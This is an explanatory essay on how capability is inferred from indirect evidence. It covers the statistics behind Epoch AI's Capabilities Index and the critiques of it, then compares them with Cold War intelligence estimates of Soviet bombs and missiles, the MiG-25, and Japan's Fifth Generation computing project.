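The benchmark scores don't determine where zero falls on the scale or how large a point is. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, specifies GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. Ho and colleagues had set the difficulty of WinoGrande to zero, and on their scale GPT-5 at high effort scored 2.65.

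Only differences between scores can be interpreted, because the zero point is arbitrary. GPT-5's score of 150 does not make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no score corresponds to artificial general intelligence. A 10-point lead multiplies a model's odds on a benchmark (its expected score divided by one minus that score) by e^(10α), which is about 2.2 for WeirdML and 8 for ARC-AGI.

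Epoch AI also suggests that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that the curve Epoch assumes determines the size of each interval, much as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by convention. He considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem in practice, since a straight line with its ends cut off fits the data about as well and gives the same broad picture.

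### Uncertainty and the best setting

In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch reports the mean of each model's range and a 90% interval. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes give little information. The calculation also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because their values are fixed by definition, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

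Epoch AI gives these values in an analysis of the leading models over time:

| Model | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

The intervals for o1 and o3 are separate, but Gemini's overlaps both. Overlap does not prove a tie, because errors in a shared benchmark can shift both models' scores in the same direction. An analyst can compare two models more directly with a Bayesian fit, by counting how often one scores higher across thousands of simulated sets of values. None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that Epoch chose the wrong benchmarks.

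Epoch publishes one value per model, using the model's best result on each benchmark across its reasoning settings. This favors models tested at many settings, the same selection effect that private variants create on Chatbot Arena. If five equally good settings each have an independent random error of 2 percentage points, the best score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. That corresponds to about one index point if the benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and the model scores near 50%.

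The combined score may also describe a system nobody runs, if the best mathematics result came from one setting and the best coding result from another. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the index leaves out speed and price, so it can't show which model is better on a fixed budget.

### The evidence for a single dimension

A single number is a reasonable summary if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The typical correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

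These correlations may exaggerate how well benchmarks agree about current models. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and many benchmarks include both old and new models, which almost any test would put in the same order. For example, suppose two benchmarks cover the same nine models, three from each of three generations. If both rank every newer generation above every older one but put the three models within each generation in opposite orders, their rank correlation is still 0.80, even though they disagree about which of the newest models is best.

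Ho and colleagues also checked how well the index predicts the scores it summarizes. It accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. On SWE-bench Verified, its prediction was too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

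### "Claudiness" and the four-axis model

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in benchmark scores that a single number misses. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weight to all the main benchmarks, as one would expect of a measure of general capability.

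The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and carrying out multi-step tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Epoch filled in the many missing scores with estimates from similar models, which makes such a small component harder to trust.

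The same article offers two explanations for the dominant first component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may be working separately on many abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. If the second explanation is right, a high index score would be a poor guide to performance on an unusual task that requires a skill no developer had worked on. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for this explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become equally strong at advanced mathematics.

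A single scale works less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. In 2026 researchers outside Epoch extended the index to four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long multi-step tasks, and older question-answering tests. They also added human groups ranging from average people to committees of experts. Leading models were ahead of every human group on the science axis, but experts still led on puzzles.

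The four-axis model predicted scores better than a single scale, but its results depended on added assumptions. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. The calculation settled on one set of axes only after they assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that newer models in a family tend to be better. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, with the leading models still behind the average person on puzzles. More axes also don't always help. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which analyses models' answers to individual questions, got better results from a separate scale for each benchmark than from one common scale or a multidimensional one.

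### Giving every model the same practice

Benchmarks may disagree because models have different abilities, or because developers have prepared them for different tests. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to separate these explanations by giving every model the same extra training, a method two of them had proposed earlier. They used 61 open-weight models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that came with training examples. They tested each model as it was, then trained a separate copy for each benchmark on that benchmark's examples, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on the benchmark's separate test questions.

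They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders.

| | Models as released | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average for NQ-Open, a question-answering test, with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
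| Variation captured by the first component | 70% | 86% |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.52 means two benchmarks rank 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.76 means they do so for 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The wide range of model sizes probably raised agreement in both columns, but it can't explain the increase, because both columns use the same models.

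To check whether the extra training had made the models artificially alike, the researchers measured how well copies without that training predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after the models' release. Among models that had not been trained to follow instructions, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after the extra training, with an average tau of 0.78, so the extra training seems to have revealed differences that already existed. For instruction-trained models, the average tau was only 0.51.

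The study suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from unequal preparation, but it does not show that this holds for the largest commercial models. Its benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice and included no long multi-step tasks of the kind behind Claudiness. The rankings after training measure a model's potential, which matters most to a company that will adapt the model. The original scores are more useful to a customer who will use the model as released.

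Many newer benchmarks don't provide training examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a workaround that trains a model on a single example and then has it practise on the test questions. The method made model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agree much more closely.

### Large gaps, small gaps and acceleration

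A large gap on the index would probably remain if the benchmarks changed. GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplies the odds of success by about five even on a benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's. Only a very unusual selection of tests would reverse that lead.

Small gaps are much less secure. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any questions or answers. Suppose that coding tests put model P at 155 and model Q at 150, while mathematics tests put P at 150 and Q at 154. With three equally informative tests of each kind, P leads by 152.5 to 152.0. If one of the mathematics tests is split in two, Q leads by 152.3 to 152.1. Ho and colleagues found the top ten models within about 0.2 units of each other on the old scale, or roughly four months of progress at the rate they measured.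 Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering are more useful for choosing between models this close.

Claims about acceleration also depend on the benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that the best index score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but warns that its estimates for pre-2023 models are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had found a similar change, by a factor of 1.95, just below the factor of 2 they required to count it as an acceleration. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it gave a false positive 38% of the time on average.

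Lewis argues that the apparent acceleration may come from the tests, because researchers design and choose benchmarks in response to the models they want to compare. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024, along with many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Suppose, for example, that models' knowledge improves by a steady 5 points a year and their reasoning by 15. An index that weights the two equally rises by 10 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight on reasoning to 80%, the index rises by 13 points a year, although neither ability is improving any faster.

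In Epoch's data, Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, which fits his explanation. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, because newer benchmarks may separate models better and the formula may correctly account for that.

Epoch's criteria for choosing benchmarks partly support the objection. It looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated, and whether a test is saturated depends on how current models score. In its article on Claudiness, Epoch also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. To limit the related bias of developers publishing only their best results, Epoch runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. It concedes that developers can still optimize their models for particular benchmarks.

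Epoch's main evidence that the acceleration was real is that progress also sped up in 2024 on a group of mathematics benchmarks and on METR's time horizon, where Epoch AI puts the acceleration at 40%. An index built from WeirdML alone showed no such change. Lewis thinks the mathematics and METR checks may share the fault he describes, because most of the mathematics benchmarks were new and METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply. WeirdML's tests did not change partway through, but they cover only one kind of work.

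## The Soviet atomic bomb and the missile gap: American estimates, 1949 to 1961

American intelligence analysts in the early Cold War had to judge Soviet weapons they could not examine, whereas anyone who doubts an AI model's benchmark score can test the model again. The analysts made two large errors, first underestimating Soviet progress and then overestimating it. In July 1949 they thought the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union exploded one the next month. In early 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready on launchers by mid-1961, but it had four.

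### The atomic bomb

On 1 July 1949 the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee, made up of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission, completed a secret report, *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project*. The committee put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The CIA had given the president the same two dates a year earlier, in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*.

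The CIA's first forecast, in October 1946, was that the Soviets would have an atomic bomb some time between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that further analysis made the forecast more precise but less accurate. On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, CIA analysts repeated their forecast of mid-1953. According to Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, they gave the same date in September, three days before President Truman announced that the Soviets had already tested a bomb.

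The analysts chose a late date mainly because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the high-grade ore, which is at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1–2%. The analysts took their figures for Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys and had no direct evidence of the deposits in the Ural Mountains that the Soviets were mining by 1946.

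American analysts based their estimate of the earliest possible Soviet bomb on the pace of the American project. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after running that reactor, in July 1945, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and called the result, January 1950, the "absolute lower limit". The Soviets tested their first bomb four months before that date.

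Steury points out that the Soviets had several advantages over the original American project. They could draw on captured German scientists, a published American account of the work, spies inside the American project, and the knowledge that a bomb was possible. CIA analysts believed until at least 1950 that the spies had not helped.

Strong evidence against the uranium assumption had arrived in 1947. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3–5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no use on that scale except in making uranium metal, and shipping papers showed three rail cars of it leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow. With 30 tons of calcium a month, the Soviets could have made up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw that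 this implied two large reactors, but they trusted old geological estimates over the informant's current reports and concluded that the Soviets didn't have enough ore to supply them.

By July 1949 they also knew of a large programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need, and of a finished plant that looked designed to extract plutonium. In a cover memo to the committee's report, Gordon Arneson of the State Department explained that this plant was the reason for giving mid-1950 as the earliest date. He added that the committee had assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly, because military planners used the estimates. Even with that assumption, the earliest date was about ten months too late.

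A month after the test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, complained of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence" and blamed the reliance on geological reasoning. In October the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) attributed the bomb's early completion to the top priority the Soviets had given the project.

### The missile estimates

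The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. American agencies set out their joint judgements in secret reports called National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reports that the agencies judged in an NIE of 12 November 1957 that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme.

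The December estimate, NIE 11-10-57, forecast up to ten prototype missiles ready for use sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), it also brought the date for 500 missiles forward to between mid-1960 and mid-1961. NIE 11-5-58, issued the following August, gave slightly later dates, with 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The United States expected to have 65 of its own Atlas missiles ready by 1961, and the difference became known as the missile gap.

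Kaplan argues that the figure of 500 came from an earlier mistake. Air Force analysts had predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s, partly because they thought the Soviets would need that many to attack their targets in the United States. They supported the prediction with the floor space of a Moscow aircraft factory and an assumption that it built bombers in batches of ten. CIA economists found from the planes' tail numbers that the batches contained only five. After Sputnik the agencies dropped the bomber forecast, and Kaplan says the Air Force reused the number for its forecast of Soviet ICBMs.

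Test counts soon cast doubt on the missile forecast too. By August 1958 American sensors had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. A panel of missile experts expected 20 to 30 more between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August 1959 the Soviets had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the next National Intelligence Estimates abandoned the idea of a crash effort.

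The agencies still disagreed about how large the force would become. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA internal history by Parkinson and Potter, traces the open split to NIE 11-8-59, which appeared in February 1960. In NIE 11-8-60, that August, the director of the CIA favoured a forecast of 400 missiles by mid-1963, the Air Force favoured 700, and the Army and Navy favoured 200. The document had 36 dissenting footnotes.

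| Date of estimate | 1961: CIA or majority | 1961: Air Force | Mid-1963: CIA or majority | Mid-1963: Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Roughly unchanged | About 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| Actual number, from later analysis | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

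(The 1961 columns are for mid-1961, except that the majority's 10–25 is for September.)

The majority's February 1960 forecast of Soviet missiles was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961, but only four or five times too high for mid-1963, because the Soviets had begun to deploy newer missiles by then. Even the lowest forecast in August 1960, from the Army and Navy, was about 50 missiles by mid-1961, over 12 times the true number. Bird and Bird conclude that the United States was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

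### How the estimates went wrong

The forecasters treated what the Soviets could build as a guide to what they were building. In NIE 11-8-59, the low forecast assumed the output of one missile factory and the high forecast the output of two. A factory's capacity limits how many missiles it can make but doesn't show how many the government has ordered or how many launchers are ready to fire them. In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, asked for separate figures for the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had.

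Success in space also made the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM, look like a better weapon than it was. It flew reliably and launched Soviet spacecraft for years, but its very cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and it needed massive launch pads served by rail. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and to develop a smaller missile. The Americans didn't know this at the time, so each new test of the SS-6 looked like further preparation for a large force. Parkinson and Potter consider this the main flaw in NIE 11-8-59, though they note that the tests were the strongest evidence available.

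The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. The historian Timothy Naftali said at a JFK Library panel discussion, *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, that Soviet records show Khrushchev bluffed because he knew his country was behind and feared that the Americans would take advantage of its weakness.

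American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of Soviet territory, so missiles could have been somewhere else. The estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment. That is reasonable when little of the country has been searched, but the weight given to a failed search should depend on how much it would have found if the missiles existed.

Suppose planes have photographed 20% of the likely territory and each launch complex has eight launchers. A force of 160 launchers would need 20 complexes. If the photographed area is a fair sample, the chance of missing all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, while the chance of missing a single complex is 80%. Finding nothing is therefore about 70 times as likely if there is one complex as if there are 20. An analyst who first thought the large force ten times as likely should now think the small one about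 seven times as likely.

The calculation fails if the Soviets avoided building where the planes flew or if the analysts couldn't recognize a launch site, and both were real possibilities in 1960. Still, a working group that reviewed about 95 suspected locations that year could confirm only one, the test range. CIA analyst Roland Inlow estimated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and he had seen no sign of such an effort. Gaps in the photographs could explain why analysts found so few launch sites, but not why there was no sign of construction on that scale.

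### Budgets and the 1960 election

Each military service's forecast supported its own case for funding. More Soviet missiles would justify more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force operated, and the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. Kaplan gives this motive much weight and contrasts the Air Force with the CIA, whose analysts had nothing to gain from a low figure. Gene Poteat, a former CIA officer on the same panel as Naftali, thought the gap arose simply because the United States had gathered too little intelligence. The CIA history says the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It blames the Soviet successes of 1957 and the way politicians compared Soviet forecasts with American plans.

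Budgets can explain why the Air Force's figures were higher than the Navy's, but not why every agency overestimated the force for mid-1961, including the Army and Navy, which had a reason to estimate low. The Navy's relative accuracy is also weak evidence of better analysis. According to Kaplan, its intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb, because he doubted that any other country had the skill. The same low opinion of Soviet science that had misled him about the bomb lowered the Navy's missile forecast and so made it more accurate.

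Industry also had an interest. In August 1958 Senator Stuart Symington took Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas missile, to see CIA director Allen Dulles. Lanphier claimed that the Soviets had tested far more than six ICBMs. In his company's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so six tests were too few for a forecast of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960. He was right that the two figures conflicted, but the error was in the forecast. A committee found nothing to support his claim and suspected that his sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

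The secrecy of the estimates also misled people outside government. Researchers at RAND, an institute that worked for the Air Force, checked their conclusions about American vulnerability by assuming 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500, which they thought was a generous range. They got their figures only from the Air Force, so they didn't know that other agencies were predicting as few as 50.

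John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that Kennedy had no access to the secret intelligence, because Dulles briefed him on 23 July 1960 and discussed Soviet missiles. Still, Day thinks Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force while so much Soviet territory remained unexamined. The official forecast was still well over 100 launchers by mid-1961, so even a full briefing would not have told him that the gap was imaginary. As president, Kennedy joked on a secret recording that he, "a patriotic and misguided man", had helped spread the myth.

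### The British comparison

Between 1957 and 1961, British analysts had nearly the same raw intelligence as the Americans and estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately. For most of that period, they did poorly on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe. The Americans did better on these, since the evidence of 1961 strongly supported their existing estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers.

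The British success came largely from the two countries' different assumptions about Soviet plans, which both were slow to revise. Both had much the same reports, so better information can't explain it, and greater skill is unlikely to, because the British did not do better on the other missiles. When the evidence is this thin, one accurate forecast is little reason to trust the same analysts on the next question. British intelligence also came closer on the atomic bomb. In 1948 it forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, while the American date was mid-1953. Both dates were too late because of the same mistaken belief about uranium.

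When two teams work from the same reports, comparing their answers is a useful check because any difference must come from something other than the evidence. Agreement is less informative, because both teams can make the same mistake, as they did about uranium.

### Photographs and a spy

The Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, ending U-2 flights over their territory. The plane was due to photograph two suspected missile sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya. In August the first fully successful CORONA spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but they covered vast areas that no plane had reached.

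That same month Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, made contact with the CIA and the British. In a May 1961 report he called the missile gap a hoax and described the Soviet ICBM force as practically nonexistent, though he warned that the Soviets would eventually build many missiles. Parkinson and Potter think his word alone would not have settled the question. A spy can be misinformed or lying, so photographs could help check his claims, while he could report on what Soviet leaders intended, which photographs can't show.

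Analysts had also learned that a new type of missile had exploded at the Soviet test range in October 1960, killing many people, and they detected its first test flights early in 1961. The Soviets therefore probably did not plan to deploy the SS-6 in large numbers.

By the summer of 1961 satellites had photographed launch complexes under construction, which analysts recognized because the pads closely resembled some at the test range. Many other suspected locations turned out to be empty. In September NIE 11-8/1-61, CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), reduced the estimate of the current force to 10–25 launchers. The analysts believed they now had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

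The Air Force disagreed and estimated about 50 launchers, partly because it took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a substantial ICBM force. Khrushchev was acting aggressively partly to hide the lack of one. Even the lower estimate was too high, because the analysts had allowed for a few complexes they had not found.

Photographs of construction sites also improved the forecast. A complex took about two years to build, or perhaps 18 months with practice, so most of the launchers that could be ready by mid-1963 had to be under construction already or about to be. The analysts worked out a range from the number of complexes, at eight launchers each:

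- *Low:* six complexes under construction and two more by the end of the year make 64 launchers. Adding the 10 thought to exist already gives 74.
- *High:* eight under construction and four more by the end of the year make 96. Adding 25 gives 121.

They rounded this to 75–125 launchers by mid-1963. The actual number was 91.

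## The MiG-25 and Japan's Fifth Generation project: strength inferred from records and plans

In 1967 Western observers saw a new Soviet jet, the MiG-25, and overestimated its agility. In the early 1980s many American and European experts took a Japanese research plan as a sign that Japan would soon lead the world in AI. The evidence was good in both cases, but it didn't support these conclusions, because speed records show only what an aircraft can do once under special conditions, and a plan shows only what its writers hope to build.

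### What observers could see of the MiG-25

Four prototypes of the MiG-25, which NATO called the Foxbat, flew at an air show near Moscow in July 1967. Observers saw large wings and huge air intakes. The aircraft had set its first speed record in 1965, and in October 1967 one averaged 2,981 km/h around a 500 km circuit.

The records were genuine, but the aircraft that set them were not standard MiG-25s. Engineers had removed equipment to make them lighter, and the aircraft that reached 37,650 metres in 1977 had more powerful engines than those in service. Meta's specially tuned Llama 4 Maverick similarly differed from the version that customers received.

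Western intelligence first assessed the MiG-25 as a fighter-bomber and interceptor that could exceed Mach 2.5. The speed estimate was right, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ascendent Eagle* (2013), the US Air Force also thought the plane looked extremely agile.

Large wings help an aircraft turn tightly only if its wing loading, its weight divided by its wing area, is low. Analysts could estimate the MiG-25's wing area, about 660 square feet, from photographs, but they had to guess its weight. They assumed that an aircraft this fast was made mostly of titanium, which is strong, light and resistant to heat. At 40,000 pounds, its wing loading would have been about 61 pounds per square foot, excellent for a dogfight, but it actually weighed 64,000 pounds without weapons, which made its wing loading 97.

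Range was just as hard to judge from outside. A large airframe has room for a lot of fuel, but a photograph doesn't show how fast the engines burn it.

### What the examination found

On 6 September 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25 to Hakodate in northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. American experts helped take the aircraft apart, and Japan returned it to the Soviet Union in pieces 67 days after it landed.

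| | What observers had inferred | What the aircraft was like |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Mostly titanium | About 80% nickel steel and 9% titanium |
| Weight without weapons | Light for its size | 64,000 pounds (29,000 kg) |
| Turning limit | Extreme agility | 2.2 g with full tanks, 4.5 g at most |
| Top speed | Mach 3 or more | Mach 2.8 in normal use |
| Range | Long | Combat radius of about 300 km |

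A turn at 4.5 g presses the pilot and the aircraft down with four and a half times the force of gravity. The radius of a level turn at speed v and load n is

r = v² / (9.81 × √(n² − 1))

At 300 metres a second, an aircraft limited to 4.5 g needs a turning radius of at least 2.1 km, while a fighter that can withstand 7 g needs 1.3 km. The MiG-25 was limited to 2.2 g with full tanks, so it would need 4.7 km.

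The MiG-25's engines had enough thrust for Mach 3.2, but at that speed they could run out of control and destroy themselves. Radar operators had tracked one of the aircraft at that speed over the Sinai Peninsula in the early 1970s. Their measurement was correct, but it was a poor guide to how fast the aircraft could routinely fly, because the flight ruined the engines.

Time's *Bonanza or Bust?* (1976) gave the MiG-25's maximum range as 1,200 miles, compared with 2,100 for the American F-4 Phantom. At low altitude, where jets burn more fuel, the MiG-25 could cover only about 740 miles. Most of its electronics used vacuum tubes instead of transistors. An American expert told Time that repairs to the outside looked like the work of a "country tinker".

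Some of these features were sensible choices. Steel was cheap and easy to weld, whereas Soviet engineers could not stop thin welded titanium from cracking. Vacuum tubes tolerate heat, and the radar's enormous power made it hard to jam. The same experts thought the engines as advanced as anything from General Electric or Rolls-Royce. The radar's worst fault was that it could not pick out low-flying aircraft against the ground, and by then bomber crews were training to attack at low altitude.

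The examination had limits. The experts ran the engines only on the ground, and Belenko had left behind the four missiles the aircraft normally carried, so they could not determine its full combat value. They also had only one version of the aircraft. Time reported that the United States had tracked the reconnaissance version over much longer distances, and described Belenko's aircraft as an early, worn model, though Air & Space Forces Magazine calls it brand new.

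### What the aircraft did well

The MiG-25 was good at the job it was designed for, which was intercepting fast, high-flying bombers and reconnaissance aircraft. That job requires speed and altitude much more than tight turns. Soviet crews flew about 20 reconnaissance missions over Israeli-held Sinai in 1971 and 1972. Israeli F-4s fired at one of the aircraft in November 1971 but did not shoot it down. An Iraqi MiG-25 shot down an American F/A-18 on the first night of the 1991 Gulf War. The MiG-25 did less well against the American F-15, which entered service in 1976. Israeli F-15s shot down two Syrian MiG-25s in 1981.

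HistoryNet credits the MiG-25 with keeping the SR-71, America's fastest spy plane, out of Soviet airspace for several years. This is probably not the full explanation, because the United States had already stopped sending spy planes over Soviet territory in 1960, after losing a U-2.

### Did the MiG-25 shape the F-15?

The Air Force began the F-15 programme more than two years before the Moscow display, although the aircraft is often described as America's answer to the MiG-25. *F-15 Eagle* (Ciborski, 2002), a chronology by an Air Force historian, dates the programme's start to 29 April 1965. The Air Force completed the concept package in June 1967, a month before the display.

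The main change in the design also came before the MiG-25 appeared in public. Acquisition Talk (2020) quotes Jack Neufeld's history of the programme, which describes an early proposal for an aircraft of more than 60,000 pounds with a wing loading of 110 pounds per square foot. By the spring of 1967, Colonel John Boyd and others had cut the weight to 40,000 pounds, and Boyd's calculations favoured a wing loading of 60 to 65. The Americans had therefore already rejected a design with roughly the weight and wing loading of the real MiG-25.

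The war in Vietnam gave the United States a reason to want a more agile fighter. American aircraft there rarely shot down more than two enemy fighters for each one they lost, compared with about ten in Korea. In May 1967 the Pentagon's research director asked an advisory panel whether to seek superiority through the aircraft or through its missiles. The panel's report, *Fighter Aircraft* (Defense Science Board, 1968), used experience from Southeast Asia and earlier wars to argue that pilots would still have to fight at close range.

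The display probably affected the programme's urgency and political support more than its basic shape. The Air Force awarded study contracts in December 1967 and chose McDonnell Douglas as the builder two years later. It asked for a fighter better than any existing or projected Soviet one, and an exaggerated view of the MiG-25 would have raised that standard. But Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who had wanted the Air Force and Navy to share aircraft, announced his departure in November 1967, which also made approval easier. We can't separate the two effects from the dates alone. The clearest direct response was a long-range missile called Seek Bat, which never entered service.

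### A plan for thinking machines

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981 and began it in April 1982. The name came from counting four earlier generations of computers, based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. The new machines were supposed to reason, understand speech and translate between languages.

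The computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi led the work at ICOT, a new institute in Tokyo. The institute opened with about 40 young researchers, most of them on loan from eight electronics companies. Over ten years the project spent more than 50 billion yen, or about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates.

Fuchi's team chose logic programming as its foundation. In a logic program, the programmer states facts and rules from which the computer derives the answer, rather than listing the steps to carry out, as in an ordinary program. One rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. If the program also contains the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chie's parent, the computer can infer that Aiko is Chie's grandparent.

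A large problem requires many such inferences, and a computer with many processors can make some of them at the same time. ICOT aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second, at least a thousand times the speed of the logic systems then in use. The plan relied on the unproven assumption that faster inference, together with a large store of knowledge, would produce intelligent behaviour.

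### Why the plan looked like a coming lead

The Stanford AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans about the project in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge would become the main source of national wealth, and that the country that built the best machines for processing it would gain a lasting economic advantage. They accepted that the plan was risky but thought even partial success would be valuable.

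Japan's recent record made the warning plausible. The same ministry had organized a chip research programme in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s Japanese companies had most of the market for the newest memory chips. Japanese carmakers had also taken a large share of American sales.

Memory chips were a poor precedent for the Fifth Generation, however. Engineers already knew what a better memory chip would be, and Japanese companies excelled at making a known product more cheaply and reliably. No one knew how to build a computer that understood ordinary conversation. The project also spent only about $40 million a year, while IBM alone spent more than $2 billion on research and development in 1983.

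The missile forecasters had misjudged Soviet intentions. Readers of the Japanese plan knew what Japan intended to build but gave too little weight to whether anyone could build it. Some also stood to gain from the alarm. Feigenbaum had helped found companies that sold expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and he and McCorduck called for a national centre for such work.

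### The responses

Western governments and companies soon announced programmes of their own:

- *United States, government:* The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years.
- *United States, industry:* Computer and chip companies formed a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, with a budget of tens of millions of dollars a year.
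- *Britain:* The Alvey Programme began in 1983 with £350 million, of which the government provided £200 million and industry the rest.
- *European Community:* The first phase of ESPRIT, from 1984, had about 1.5 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency), half from public funds and half from the participants.

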